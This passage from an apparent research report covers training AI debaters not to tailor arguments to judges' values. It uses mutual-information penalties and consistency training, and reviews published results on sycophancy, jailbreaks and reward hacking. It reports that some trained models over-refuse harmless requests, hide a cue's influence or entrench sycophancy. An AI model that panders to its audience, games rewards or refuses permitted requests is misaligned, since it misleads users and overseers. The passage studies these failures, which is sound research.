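The penalty is based on the formal idea of counterfactual invariance, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines for predictive models. For instance, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change how positive a model rates the review. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the irrelevant feature had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, ignoring cases with probability zero.

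In a debate, X(z) is the prompt with judge profile z. A debater can produce different speeches from the same prompt, so invariance requires each speech to have the same probability under every profile. Veitch and colleagues worked with ordinary datasets, which don't show the same review written with a different sentiment, so they relied on indirect statistical signs of invariance. A trainer who writes the judge profiles can generate every version of the prompt and compare the results directly.

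Counterfactual fairness applies the same idea to decisions about people. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair if its probabilities would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Changing the group also changes whatever the group influences, so ignoring a protected attribute may not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a racial group that is no more accident-prone than any other. An insurer that ignores race but charges more for red cars will still charge that group more. Likewise, deleting the judge's outlook from a profile does little if the profile still contains a clue to it, such as the fact that the judge owns a shop.

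If these definitions applied to the whole profile, they would forbid plain language for a layperson. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to permit some kinds of dependence. It discusses admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Choice of department is a resolving variable if it is an acceptable reason for the difference in admission rates. Discrimination remains unresolved if the attribute affects the decision by any route that avoids the resolving variables. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar test, path-specific counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same if the attribute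 changes only along the unfair routes.

In debate, the judge's knowledge can be the resolving variable. A judge who cares about the environment may have read a lot about air pollution. The debater is then allowed to skip the basics, but not to change its case to suit the judge's values.

To state this precisely, fix the question and the side, and let v be the judge's outlook, k the judge's knowledge and Y the speech. Let m(Y) be the parts of the speech that should match across outlooks, and c(Y) its main claims and reasons. The requirement has two parts:

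- P(m(Y) | v, k) = P(m(Y) | v′, k) for all outlooks v and v′ and every level of knowledge k.
- P(c(Y) | v, k) = P(c(Y) | v, k′) for every outlook v and all levels of knowledge k and k′.

The first equation requires the debater to make the same argument to judges who have the same knowledge but different outlooks. The second allows the debater to adapt its explanation to what a judge knows, but not to change its case because a judge knows less.

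The definition assumes that knowledge is a legitimate reason to change a speech, a value judgement that no dataset can settle. It also assumes that m(Y) includes every feature a debater could use to target values, that the trainer can change outlook and knowledge separately, and that the debater learns about the judge only through the profile. Past debates cannot replace controlled profiles. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, observed data alone cannot show whether discrimination is unresolved, because different causal structures can produce the same data.

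### Correlated attributes, hints and missing judges

Real people's outlook and knowledge are correlated, so a profile that describes one can hint at the other. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether users of a debating website were Republicans or Democrats. It scored 0.750 from their political arguments, 0.698 from their science arguments and 0.687 from their health arguments, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

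A debater might similarly assume that traffic engineers favour cars, and leave out the argument about clean air whenever the judge is an engineer. The two engineers would then get the same speech, so only a comparison with laypeople would reveal the omission, which is why the second equation is needed. The problem may also stay hidden if every profile states the judge's outlook, because the debater then has no need to guess it. The set should therefore include some profiles that give only the judge's knowledge.

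Describing a judge's relevant experience is probably better than naming a job or an employer, which may suggest a political outlook. Tonneau and colleagues recommend checking what else a cue conveys before using it, for example by asking the model what it infers about the person. This check can miss some of a cue's effects. One of their models never inferred from a user's dialect that the user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's.

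Explicit labels are also easier to neutralise than hints spread through a conversation. Weeber and colleagues found that highly explicit statements of age, gender or race produced larger differences between personas than more implicit cues did. A penalty therefore has larger differences to reduce when the profile contains a label, but reducing them may not stop the debater from responding to hints. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), alignment training brought explicit social bias close to zero in a small Llama model while its implicit bias stayed about the same. Sun, Mao and colleagues suggest a reason in *Aligned but Blind* (2025). They found that aligned models fail to represent race internally in ambiguous contexts, which probably leaves their safeguards inactive. Making the models more aware of race reduced the bias. Stereotyping is not the same as tailoring an argument, but a debater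 trained only on labels could plausibly learn to ignore them and still respond to hints.

Hints also reveal more when combined. Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score on non-political Reddit comments from 0.606 for a single text to 0.799 by combining its most confident guesses about each user. A judge who asks questions throughout a debate could reveal as much. Imran and colleagues point out that such information may be spread across a text, leaving no particular passage to remove.

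Each profile should therefore come in several forms, such as a label, a few background facts and an earlier conversation. Tonneau and colleagues found that the way they signalled race mattered more than which race they signalled. The changes in advice for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 under the same type of cue, compared with only about 0.66 for the same group under different types of cue. So a debater that passes a test with labels may fail one with conversations. Realistic conversations also differ in topic, length and style, which makes it harder to tell what caused a change in the speech.

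The profiles may leave out some kinds of judge. Veitch and colleagues note that a model that depends on a feature can appear independent of it if some values of that feature never occur in the data. None of the four profiles describes a judge whose main concern is access for disabled drivers, so a debater could learn to treat the commercial and environmental judges alike and still tailor its case to this one. Even including a rare profile may not be enough, because if it appears in only 1% of comparisons, tailoring to that judge adds little to the debater's average penalty. Sampling each outlook equally often would give rare judges more weight, but only if the trainer has thought to include them.

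## Writing the penalty into the training objective

No trained debater will meet the two invariance conditions exactly, so the trainer needs to measure how far the debater falls short and penalize the shortfall. One such measure is mutual information, which quantifies how much an argument reveals about the judge who will hear it.

### The penalised objective

Let Q be the question together with the debater's assigned side, Z the judge profile and Y the argument. The debater's policy π(y | q, z) is the probability that it makes argument y given q and z. Without a penalty, training maximises W, the debater's expected win rate over questions, judges and its own choice of arguments. Any argument that wins over one kind of judge raises W, so this objective rewards tailoring.

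Learned rewards can favour tailoring outside debate too. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a reward model score the same responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Apart from a general bias towards the white and male versions, it scored a response higher under the version used to generate it.

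The penalised objective subtracts a charge for tailoring:

J = W − λ × I(Y; Z | Q)

- λ is the penalty weight, the win rate the debater gives up per unit of information.
- I(Y; Z | Q) is the mutual information between argument and profile, given the question. It measures how much a reader who knows the question learns about the judge from the argument. The unit is the nat, and finding out which of two equally likely judges will hear the argument is worth ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

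The information has to be conditional on the question because some questions may go mostly to certain judges. If engineers judge most debates about roads, an argument about junctions is evidence that the judge is an engineer, even when the debater ignores the judge's profile.

To compute the information, we divide the joint probability of an argument and a profile by the product of their separate probabilities, then average the logarithm of this ratio. The joint probability is p(z) π(y | q, z), where p(z) is the chance of drawing judge z for this question. The p(z) cancels, leaving the logarithm of π(y | q, z) / π̄(y | q), where π̄(y | q) is the debater's policy averaged over judges, Σ p(z) π(y | q, z). This average is the chance of argument y when the judge is unknown.

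Averaging that logarithm over the arguments the debater makes to judge z gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π̄ to the policy for judge z. KL divergence measures how much likelier, on a log scale, a typical argument is under one policy than under another, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. Therefore:

I(Y; Z | Q) = average over questions and judges of KL( π(· | q, z) ‖ π̄(· | q) )

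The penalty is zero if the debater treats every judge alike. With four equally likely judges, its maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, reached when the judge can always be identified from the argument.

### Three arguments and two judges

Suppose judges 1 and 2 are equally likely and the debater has three arguments, A, B and C. A wins with probability 0.8 before judge 1 and 0.5 before judge 2. B wins with probability 0.5 before judge 1 and 0.8 before judge 2. C wins with probability 0.7 before either. The table shows the best policy at several penalty weights.

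| Penalty weight | Best policy | Win rate | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each judge's favoured argument every time | 0.800 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | Favoured argument 95% of the time, the other judge's 5% | 0.786 | 0.50 |
| Just below 0.208 | Favoured argument 81% of the time, the other judge's 19% | 0.743 | 0.21 |
| Just above 0.208 | C every time | 0.700 | 0 |

To derive these figures, suppose the debater tailors in a share s of debates and uses C in the rest. When it tailors, it picks the judge's favoured argument with probability p and the other judge's favourite otherwise. C carries no information because both judges hear it equally often. The objective is therefore (1 − s) × 0.7 + s × T, where T is the value of tailoring, its win rate minus its penalty:

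T = 0.5 + 0.3p − λ [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

T is highest when ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.3/λ. This is a special case of a result that Tang and Munos (2025) use in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. With a KL penalty, the best policy's probability for each option is the reference policy's probability times e^(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here the reference policy is π̄, which gives A and B half each. When λ is 0.1, the favoured argument is e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other, which gives the 95%.

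*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) writes out the constant used for the rescaling. Substituting the solution back into T shows that the best value of tailoring is λ times the logarithm of that constant:

T = λ ln[ ½ (e^(0.8/λ) + e^(0.5/λ)) ]

At a weight of 0.1 this is 0.736, which is higher than the 0.7 from C. The switch is abrupt because the objective is linear in s, so the debater should tailor in every debate if T is above 0.7 and in none if T is below it.

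The threshold is the weight λ at which T equals 0.7. Dividing by λ and taking exponentials gives e^(0.1/λ) + e^(−0.2/λ) = 2. With x = e^(0.1/λ), this becomes x³ − 2x² + 1 = 0, which factors into (x − 1)(x² − x − 1) = 0. The root x = 1 corresponds to an infinite weight, so x must be the only other positive root, (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The threshold is therefore 0.1 / ln 1.618, or about 0.208.

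Near this weight, the two strategies earn almost the same reward, so a debater that learns in small steps may take a long time to switch from one to the other.

The debater ends up with C because C persuades the two judges best on average. C wins 70% of the time, while A or B would win 65% if used on both judges. The training objective does not measure accuracy, so if a fourth argument were the only accurate one and won 60% of the time with each judge, no penalty weight would make the debater choose it. C could be a false claim that both judges happen to like, such as that the closure would pay for itself within a year.

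The calculation also leaves out why judge 1 prefers A. If judge 1 values commerce and judge 2 values the environment, A might be the claim about shops and B the claim about air, and the penalty does what the trainer wants. But if judge 1 is an engineer and judge 2 is a layperson, A and B might be the same argument in technical and plain language. The numbers would be the same, and the penalty would push the debater towards a compromise that both judges find harder to follow.

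The trainer has to build this distinction into the objective. Using the earlier notation, with V for outlook, K for knowledge, m(Y) for the parts that should match across outlooks and c(Y) for the main claims and reasons, the objective becomes:

J = W − λ₁ × I(m(Y); V | K, Q) − λ₂ × I(c(Y); K | V, Q)

Each penalty is zero exactly when the matching invariance condition holds for the judges in the training set. A debater can now give technical and plain versions of the same case without penalty, provided that the trainer can extract m(Y) and c(Y) from a speech.

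### Training against the penalty

A method for training with this kind of penalty already exists in research on agents that hide their intentions. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent that knows its goal, which an observer has to infer from the agent's moves. The agent was trained to maximise its reward plus β times the information its actions carry about the goal, given the current state. It learns to signal its goal when β is positive and to hide it when β is negative.

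For debate, the judge profile replaces the goal, and λ replaces −β. The state is the question plus everything said so far, and an action is the next piece of text. Strouse and colleagues' base policy, which is the policy averaged over goals, becomes π̄.

Their method is a policy gradient, which makes the choices that led to a higher return more likely. The gradient of the penalty has two parts because a change in the policy affects the penalty in two ways. It changes how much the next words differ between judges at the current point in the speech, and it changes which points the speech reaches later. The update at step t is:

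A(t) ∇ ln π(next words | speech so far, z) − λ ∇ KL(policy for judge z ‖ average policy)

Here ∇ means the direction in which to change the model's parameters. The KL term makes the model's next words more similar across judges. A(t) measures how much better than expected the rest of the debate went, counting both the result and later penalties. The term containing A(t) therefore discourages openings that lead to tailoring.

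For instance, a debater might open with "What matters most here is" for every judge and then say "trade" to one and "clean air" to another. The KL term does not penalize the opening because it is identical for all judges, so only the A(t) term discourages the debater from using it.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in two small games. In one, an agent had to reach either the top left or top right corner of a five-by-five grid. An agent trained to hide its goal went straight up for as long as it could before turning. A second agent that had to infer the goal from these moves took about 30% longer to reach it than when the first agent signalled its goal.

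In the other game, each of two doors had its own key, and a master key on a longer route opened both. The agent never took the master key without a penalty, but learned to take it about half the time when trained to hide its goal. The master key corresponds to argument C, which works for both judges but wins less often than the argument each judge prefers.

These agents chose among five moves, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) at every step. Strouse and colleagues suggest sampling actions when there are too many to sum over.

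Their formula also needs a correction for speeches, because it averages the policies using each goal's original probability at every step. Once a debater has said "trade", its audience is probably the commercial judge, so the average should give that judge more weight. With fixed weights and two judges, each token can add as much as 0.69 nats to the penalty. A 300-token speech could therefore incur a penalty of about 200 nats, even though the whole speech can reveal at most 0.69 nats about the judge. The simplest correction is to average the probabilities of whole speeches. The trainer takes a speech written for one judge, computes its probability under each profile, and averages these to get π̄.

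The penalty on that speech is then λ ln[π(y | q, z) / π̄(y | q)]. In the example, with λ = 0.1, the penalty for using A on judge 1 is 0.064, because A is more typical of speeches to judge 1 than of speeches in general. For B on judge 1, the penalty is −0.236, which acts as a bonus. After these adjustments, both arguments are worth 0.736, so the debater has no reason to change how often it uses either.

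The penalty's effect depends on where this number enters the training code. Tang and Munos show that many projects treat a sampled KL estimate as a loss and differentiate it directly, which captures only part of the gradient. When the estimate is the plain log-ratio, that part averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without discouraging anything. Losses computed token by token also omit each token's effect on later ones.

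*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of applying a KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, by training language models mainly on mathematics problems. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient on average and stable training. Putting the log-ratio in the loss often made training unstable, and putting a popular alternative estimate in the reward made performance collapse.

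The reference model in those experiments was fixed, but π̄ changes as the debater learns. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward still gives the right gradient on average, because the extra terms from the changing π̄ average to zero over all judges and arguments. This holds only if the speeches come from the current version of the debater.

### Other ways to measure the difference

A trainer could compare judges in pairs instead of comparing each with the average. Pairs make it easy to compare only judges with the same knowledge, though 32 profiles form 496 pairs. The penalty also depends on the choice of divergence. In the example at a weight of 0.1, the KL divergence between the policies for the two judges is about 2.7 nats, while the mutual information is 0.50 nats. The KL divergence grows without limit as the two policies stop overlapping. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stays bounded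 because it compares each policy with the midpoint of the two. For two equally likely judges, it equals the mutual information.

Demir and colleagues tested a token-by-token version of the penalty, which they call Response Matching. They trained a small language model on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and penalised the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its next-token probabilities for the two prompts. The model did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse on open-ended ones. Its responses to the two prompts began alike and then diverged, and it inserted short demographic phrases into otherwise similar text. A debater's long speeches to different judges could diverge in the same way.

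Token-level measures are also noisy. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible text, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples. The estimate can be negative, although the true value cannot. In a debate, a negative estimate would turn the penalty into a reward for tailoring.

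Amini and colleagues reduced the noise in the divergence estimate by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token. With one sample per prompt, this cut the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, where the true divergence was 6.76. A widely used alternative had a standard deviation of 2.54.

Even with better estimates, the measure still penalises differences in wording, such as saying "lorries" to engineers and "trucks" to laypeople, when nothing else changes. Worse, the penalty has a maximum, because a whole speech cannot carry more information about the judge's identity than there is uncertainty about it. If a debater always says "pedestrianisation" to one judge and "car-free street" to the other, those words already identify the judge and the penalty is at its maximum. The debater could then change its claims as well without increasing the penalty.

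Comparing the claims in two speeches, rather than their wording, avoids penalizing a debater for using synonyms. A second model lists the claims and evidence in each speech, and the penalty depends on how many appear in the speech to one judge but not in the speech to the other. This is closer to what the trainer wants to hold constant, but the second model's errors carry over into the penalty.

The distance also needs a baseline, because speeches can differ by chance. If a debater picks A or B by tossing a coin, its choice carries no information about the judge, but two of its speeches will still differ half the time. Subtracting the average distance between two speeches written for the same judge corrects for this.

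Demir and colleagues argue that no general method extracts the relevant content from open-ended text, so they compare reward model scores instead. A simple version requires the average scores for the two prompts to match. In debate, this check would miss the tailoring completely, because A wins 0.8 with judge 1 and B wins 0.8 with judge 2.

Their better version swaps the demographic words, then scores both sets of responses under the same prompt. In the example, judge 1 would score A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, which exposes the difference. Of the four methods they tried, this one got the best ratings for open-ended answers. But it detects only differences that affect the score, and a clearer explanation also affects the score.

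A third measure uses a classifier trained to guess the judge from the speech. The debater loses reward when the classifier is confident and right. In the example, the best classifier would be right 95% of the time at a weight of 0.1, 81% just below the threshold and 50% above it. A classifier can handle many profiles at once, and the trainer can limit its input to the extracted claims. On average it underestimates how much information the speech carries about the judge, because it can use only the patterns it has learned.

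Cundy and Ermon (2020) ran into this problem in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* when they trained an agent to steer a particle without its actions revealing one coordinate of the particle's position. Their classifier assumed that the hidden coordinate followed a bell curve, and it estimated that the information fell to zero. A more flexible method found that the actions still carried information and the amount rose later in each run. A debater could likewise learn to tailor its arguments in ways the classifier cannot detect.

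### Choosing the penalty weight

The right penalty weight depends on how much win rate the trainer is willing to give up to reduce tailoring, so no formula gives it. The practical approach is to train debaters at several weights and plot each one's win rate against its measured information. The trainer then picks from the frontier, which consists of the debaters for which no other debater has both a higher win rate and less information.

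Amini and colleagues made a similar plot for a model trained to write positive film reviews, with reward on one axis and KL divergence on the other. They trained 18 models with each of two estimators of the KL divergence, at penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1. The less noisy estimator produced 76% of the models on the frontier. Results from the noisier estimator also varied more between repeated runs, so a trainer with a noisy measure should train several debaters at each weight before trusting the plot.

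Demir and colleagues tried weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for their best method. A weight of 0.2 reduced bias the most on one test with yes-or-no answers, but it lowered the general reward and the ratings of open-ended answers. They chose 0.1, which had the best ratings and lowered the reward only slightly. These numbers do not transfer to debate, because the right weight depends on the scale of the reward and on how the trainer measures the difference.

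The win rate should come from debates against a fixed opponent, because a debater that argues against a copy of itself wins half its debates at any penalty weight. The information should come from a measure that the debater did not train against, since training may have taught it to score well on the original measure while still tailoring its arguments to the judge.

The same weight will also affect questions differently. If C won 75% of the time instead of 70%, the debater would switch to it at a weight of about 0.074. If C won only 66%, the weight would have to reach about 1.1. A debater trained at 0.2 would therefore use a shared argument on questions that have a good one and keep tailoring on the others. The plot averages over questions, so it may look smooth even if the debater switches abruptly on each, and it helps to check the information question by question.

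A trainer can set a limit on the information and let training adjust the weight until the debater meets the limit, instead of fixing the weight in advance. Cundy and Ermon formulate their problem this way. In one of their tests, an agent connected its owner to websites through one of four servers, and choosing the fastest server revealed the owner's address. Without a limit, the agent's choices carried 1.38 nats of information about the address, almost the maximum. With a limit, the agent first bought access to a private network and then used the same server regardless of the address, which reduced the information to 0.0047 nats.

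A limit can also produce policies that no single weight would produce. With a limit of 0.1 nats in the A, B and C example, the best debater tailors its argument in about 49% of debates, uses C in the rest, and wins 72.1% overall. This mix may serve the judges poorly, because they cannot tell which kind of debate they are hearing.

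## Choosing a training method and what each has achieved

Researchers have trained models to ignore users' opinions, jailbreaks and a topic's political slant. Several of these methods could be adapted for debaters, though none was designed for them. Most pair a clean prompt, which contains only the request, with a wrapped prompt, which adds a cue that should not affect the answer.

An early version relied on known answers. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, took claims from labelled datasets, added a made-up user who agreed or disagreed with each one, and trained Google's Flan-PaLM models to give the correct answer either way. The models then repeated users' views up to 10% less often on questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, which is encouraging for debates about values because every training claim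 did have a correct answer. However, the researchers had to drop claims that a model could not already judge correctly, because training on them might have taught it to answer at random. A trainer has no correct answer to the main-street question, so the training target has to come from the debater itself.

### Copying the speech written without the cue

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the model's answer to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Let θ₀ be the model before this training, θ the model during it, and y the clean answer, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is:

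L(BCT) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with y sampled from p_θ₀(· | clean prompt)

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to every token of the clean answer despite the cue. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning and needs no reward or human-written answers.

For a debater, it is better for the clean prompt to keep the judge's knowledge and remove only the outlook. Leaving out the whole judge profile would be simpler, but it would also train the debater to ignore what the judge knows. The clean prompt might describe a judge with no experience of modelling road traffic, and the wrapped prompt would add that this judge gives most weight to the freedom of traders and drivers. The debater writes a plain-language speech from the clean prompt, and training teaches it to give that same speech to both the commercial layperson and the environmental layperson. The two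 engineers get a technical speech produced in the same way.

This covers the first invariance condition, which concerns judges with the same knowledge but different outlooks. The second condition is harder to meet because an engineer and a layperson should hear the same case in different words, and BCT trains the debater to reproduce the same words. A second model could rewrite the engineer's speech in plain language as a training target for the layperson's version, although it might drop a caveat.

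The targets also have to be recent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Gemini's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. A debater improves as it trains, so training it on speeches it wrote much earlier could similarly make it worse.

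### Matching the model's internal activations

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on how the model processes the prompt and leaves the response alone. Its loss is:

L(ACT) = average over t and l of ‖h_θ(wrapped, t, l) − h_θ₀(clean, t, l)‖²

Here h is the residual stream activation at token t and layer l, which is the list of numbers the model passes from one layer to the next. The clean activations come from the original model and stay fixed. The average covers only the run of tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

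A simpler experiment suggested that this might work. Irpan and colleagues recorded a small model's activations on a clean question, then pasted them in while the model read the same question with a user's wrong suggestion attached. The model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the pasted activations. The model could still refer back to the suggestion while writing its answer, which may explain some of the remaining failures.

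The order of the debater's prompt therefore matters. If the sentence about the judge's outlook comes first, ACT can match the activations on everything that follows, namely the judge's knowledge, the question and the assigned side. If it comes last, almost nothing is left to match. Even with the best order, the debater can refer back to the outlook at every word of its speech, so a long speech gives it many more opportunities to tailor than a one-letter answer. ACT also requires access to the model's activations, which many commercial fine-tuning services do not provide.

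### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off. They measured sycophancy by adding a user's wrong suggestion to MMLU questions, and resistance to jailbreaks by disguising harmful requests, for example as role play. They also checked whether the model still answered harmless requests that looked harmful.

| Measure | Before training | BCT | ACT |
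|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| MMLU accuracy with no suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Successful jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Successful jailbreaks (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

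Gemini's gains in resisting sycophancy are small, and the gain from ACT is within the margin of error, but Gemini had little room to improve. Gemma 3 27B rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and to 80.1% with ACT.

BCT was far stronger against jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. There were only 105 of these requests, and they are deliberately misleading, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests with proper answers would fix most of the problem. Using both methods together did about as well as BCT alone.

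A debater could overgeneralise in a similar way and stop responding to the judge at all, including to what the judge knows. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which models learned to follow cues less without learning which ones to follow. The equivalent remedy is to mix in pairs of prompts where the speech should change, such as one with an engineer as judge and one with a layperson.

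BCT can also make a cue's influence harder to spot. Imran and colleagues found that BCT made models much less likely to mention a cue when it still changed their answers. Their own method, rate matching, is meant to reduce this side effect.

### Correcting the debater's own speeches

BCT trains a model on finished answers, so the model gets no feedback on what it would have written itself. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model answer the wrapped prompt and then correct it token by token. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the clean prompt and scores each token:

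δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_T(yₜ | clean prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_T is the teacher. Suppose a debater has information that the judge values commerce, and it writes "customers" where the teacher, which lacks that information, would probably have written another word. Then δₜ is large and positive, and training makes "customers" less likely in that position.

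Across three models, this on-policy method reduced the rate at which they adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. Training against sycophancy with BCT also lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 percentage points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. With the on-policy method, its scores stayed within about 7 points of where they started.

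Han and colleagues also trained a second model to find jailbreaks against each defended model. This attacker is the closest thing to a debate opponent in these studies. Against Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on roughly 12% of held-out harmful requests after BCT and on none after on-policy training.

In a debate, the trainer could add up δₜ over a speech, multiply the total by the penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward for winning. This is close to the mutual information penalty, but it compares the speech with what the debater would say to a judge of unknown outlook rather than with the average over all judges. It takes less compute when there are many profiles, because each speech has to be scored only one extra time. If the frozen teacher dates from before debate training, however, the penalty will also punish the debater for learning to argue better, so the trainer would have to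 replace the teacher regularly with a newer copy of the debater.

### Rewarding balance and substance together

All of these methods require a clean answer worth copying. Political Consistency Training instead uses judge models to score responses (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*). It targets covert bias, a slant in tone, emphasis or standards of proof in an answer that may look neutral when read by itself.

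To measure this bias, the researchers matched 50 topics associated with the left to 50 associated with the right, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They made the same request about both topics, for example to argue that each was good. Four positive or negative descriptions and five phrasings of the request gave 1,000 pairs of requests. One judge model read both answers together and scored sentiment consistency, which is how evenly they treated the two topics in framing and rhetoric. Another scored each answer separately for directness and substance, and the average of these scores is the helpfulness consistency.

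Either score alone leaves a shortcut open:

- **Uniform hedging.** The model answers every political request with caveats and never commits itself. Its answers match in tone, so sentiment consistency is high, but they are not much use.
- **Uncritical agreement.** The model writes whatever the prompt invites, using any rhetoric that suits it. Every answer is helpful, but the framing is slanted in different ways on the two topics.

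Prompting alone seems to improve one kind of consistency while worsening another. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on political even-handedness, its sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

Training used about 500 prompts for each goal. The helpfulness prompts were questions about how good or bad a particular position or figure was, and rewards ranged from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. The sentiment prompts were requests to talk about a topic. For each sentiment prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. It then placed each new answer on a five-point scale between the two and rated its helpfulness. The reward was the product of a balance score and a helpfulness score. The table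 compares this product with the sum of the two scores.

| Answer | Balance score | Helpfulness score | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced but noncommittal | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the scores were added, a noncommittal answer would get the same total as a helpful but slightly slanted one, and a broken answer would get the same total as a strongly slanted one. Multiplying the scores distinguishes these cases and gives a useless answer zero, however balanced it is.

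Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any of the larger commercial models they tested. These scores came from GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training, so the model had not just learned to please its training judge. The scores still vary by judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, sentiment consistency rose from 20.6% to 45.2%.

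These pairs vary the topic but keep the audience the same. A model could treat Obama and Reagan identically and still praise both to a Democrat and criticise both to a Republican. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sycophancy by using flattering and contrarian sample answers. For a debater arguing for closure, the samples could be one speech aimed at the commercial judge and one aimed at the environmental judge, and speeches halfway between them would get the highest balance score. The samples need checking, because any slant in them shifts the midpoint. When Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs, 55.4% of them were too similar to be useful.

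In a debate, uncritical agreement with the prompt is partly what the trainer asked for, because an assigned side already requires the debater to commit. Hedging is the more worrying of the two shortcuts, because a vague speech can still win, as with the debater that never says how many vans will get in. It would therefore help to score substance separately and multiply by that score too.

### When the clean speech already panders

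BCT, ACT and on-policy training all assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it does not. They gave open models one of four faults, producing 108 misaligned models, and then applied seven consistency training methods, including BCT and ACT. The other five had a model produce its own training answers, for instance by picking the response it was most confident in or revising a draft.

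The effect depended on the fault. ACT reduced reward hacking (scoring well on a task without achieving its purpose) in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 percentage points. BCT reduced it in 19 of 20 runs, by an average of 48.5 points. Both also reduced emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. But ACT increased sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT increased it by an average of 10.0 points, although its results varied too much for this to be statistically significant. Neither method had a consistent effect on the fourth fault, relying on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

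Africa and Mani explain why their sycophancy results differ from those of Irpan and colleagues. Irpan and colleagues used models that were mostly not sycophantic on clean prompts, and they filtered their jailbreak data to prompts where the model already refused the plain request. Africa and Mani's newer study used models that were sycophantic from the start, so the clean answers often contained the sycophancy that training was supposed to remove.

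Africa and Mani also prove when selecting among several responses can make misalignment more or less common. Suppose the model writes k responses to a prompt and the trainer keeps the one with the highest score. If the probability that a response is misaligned never falls as its score rises, selection makes misalignment at least as common as before, and more so as k grows. If that probability never rises with the score, selection makes misalignment less common or leaves it unchanged. Both results follow because the best of k responses tends to score higher than a single response.

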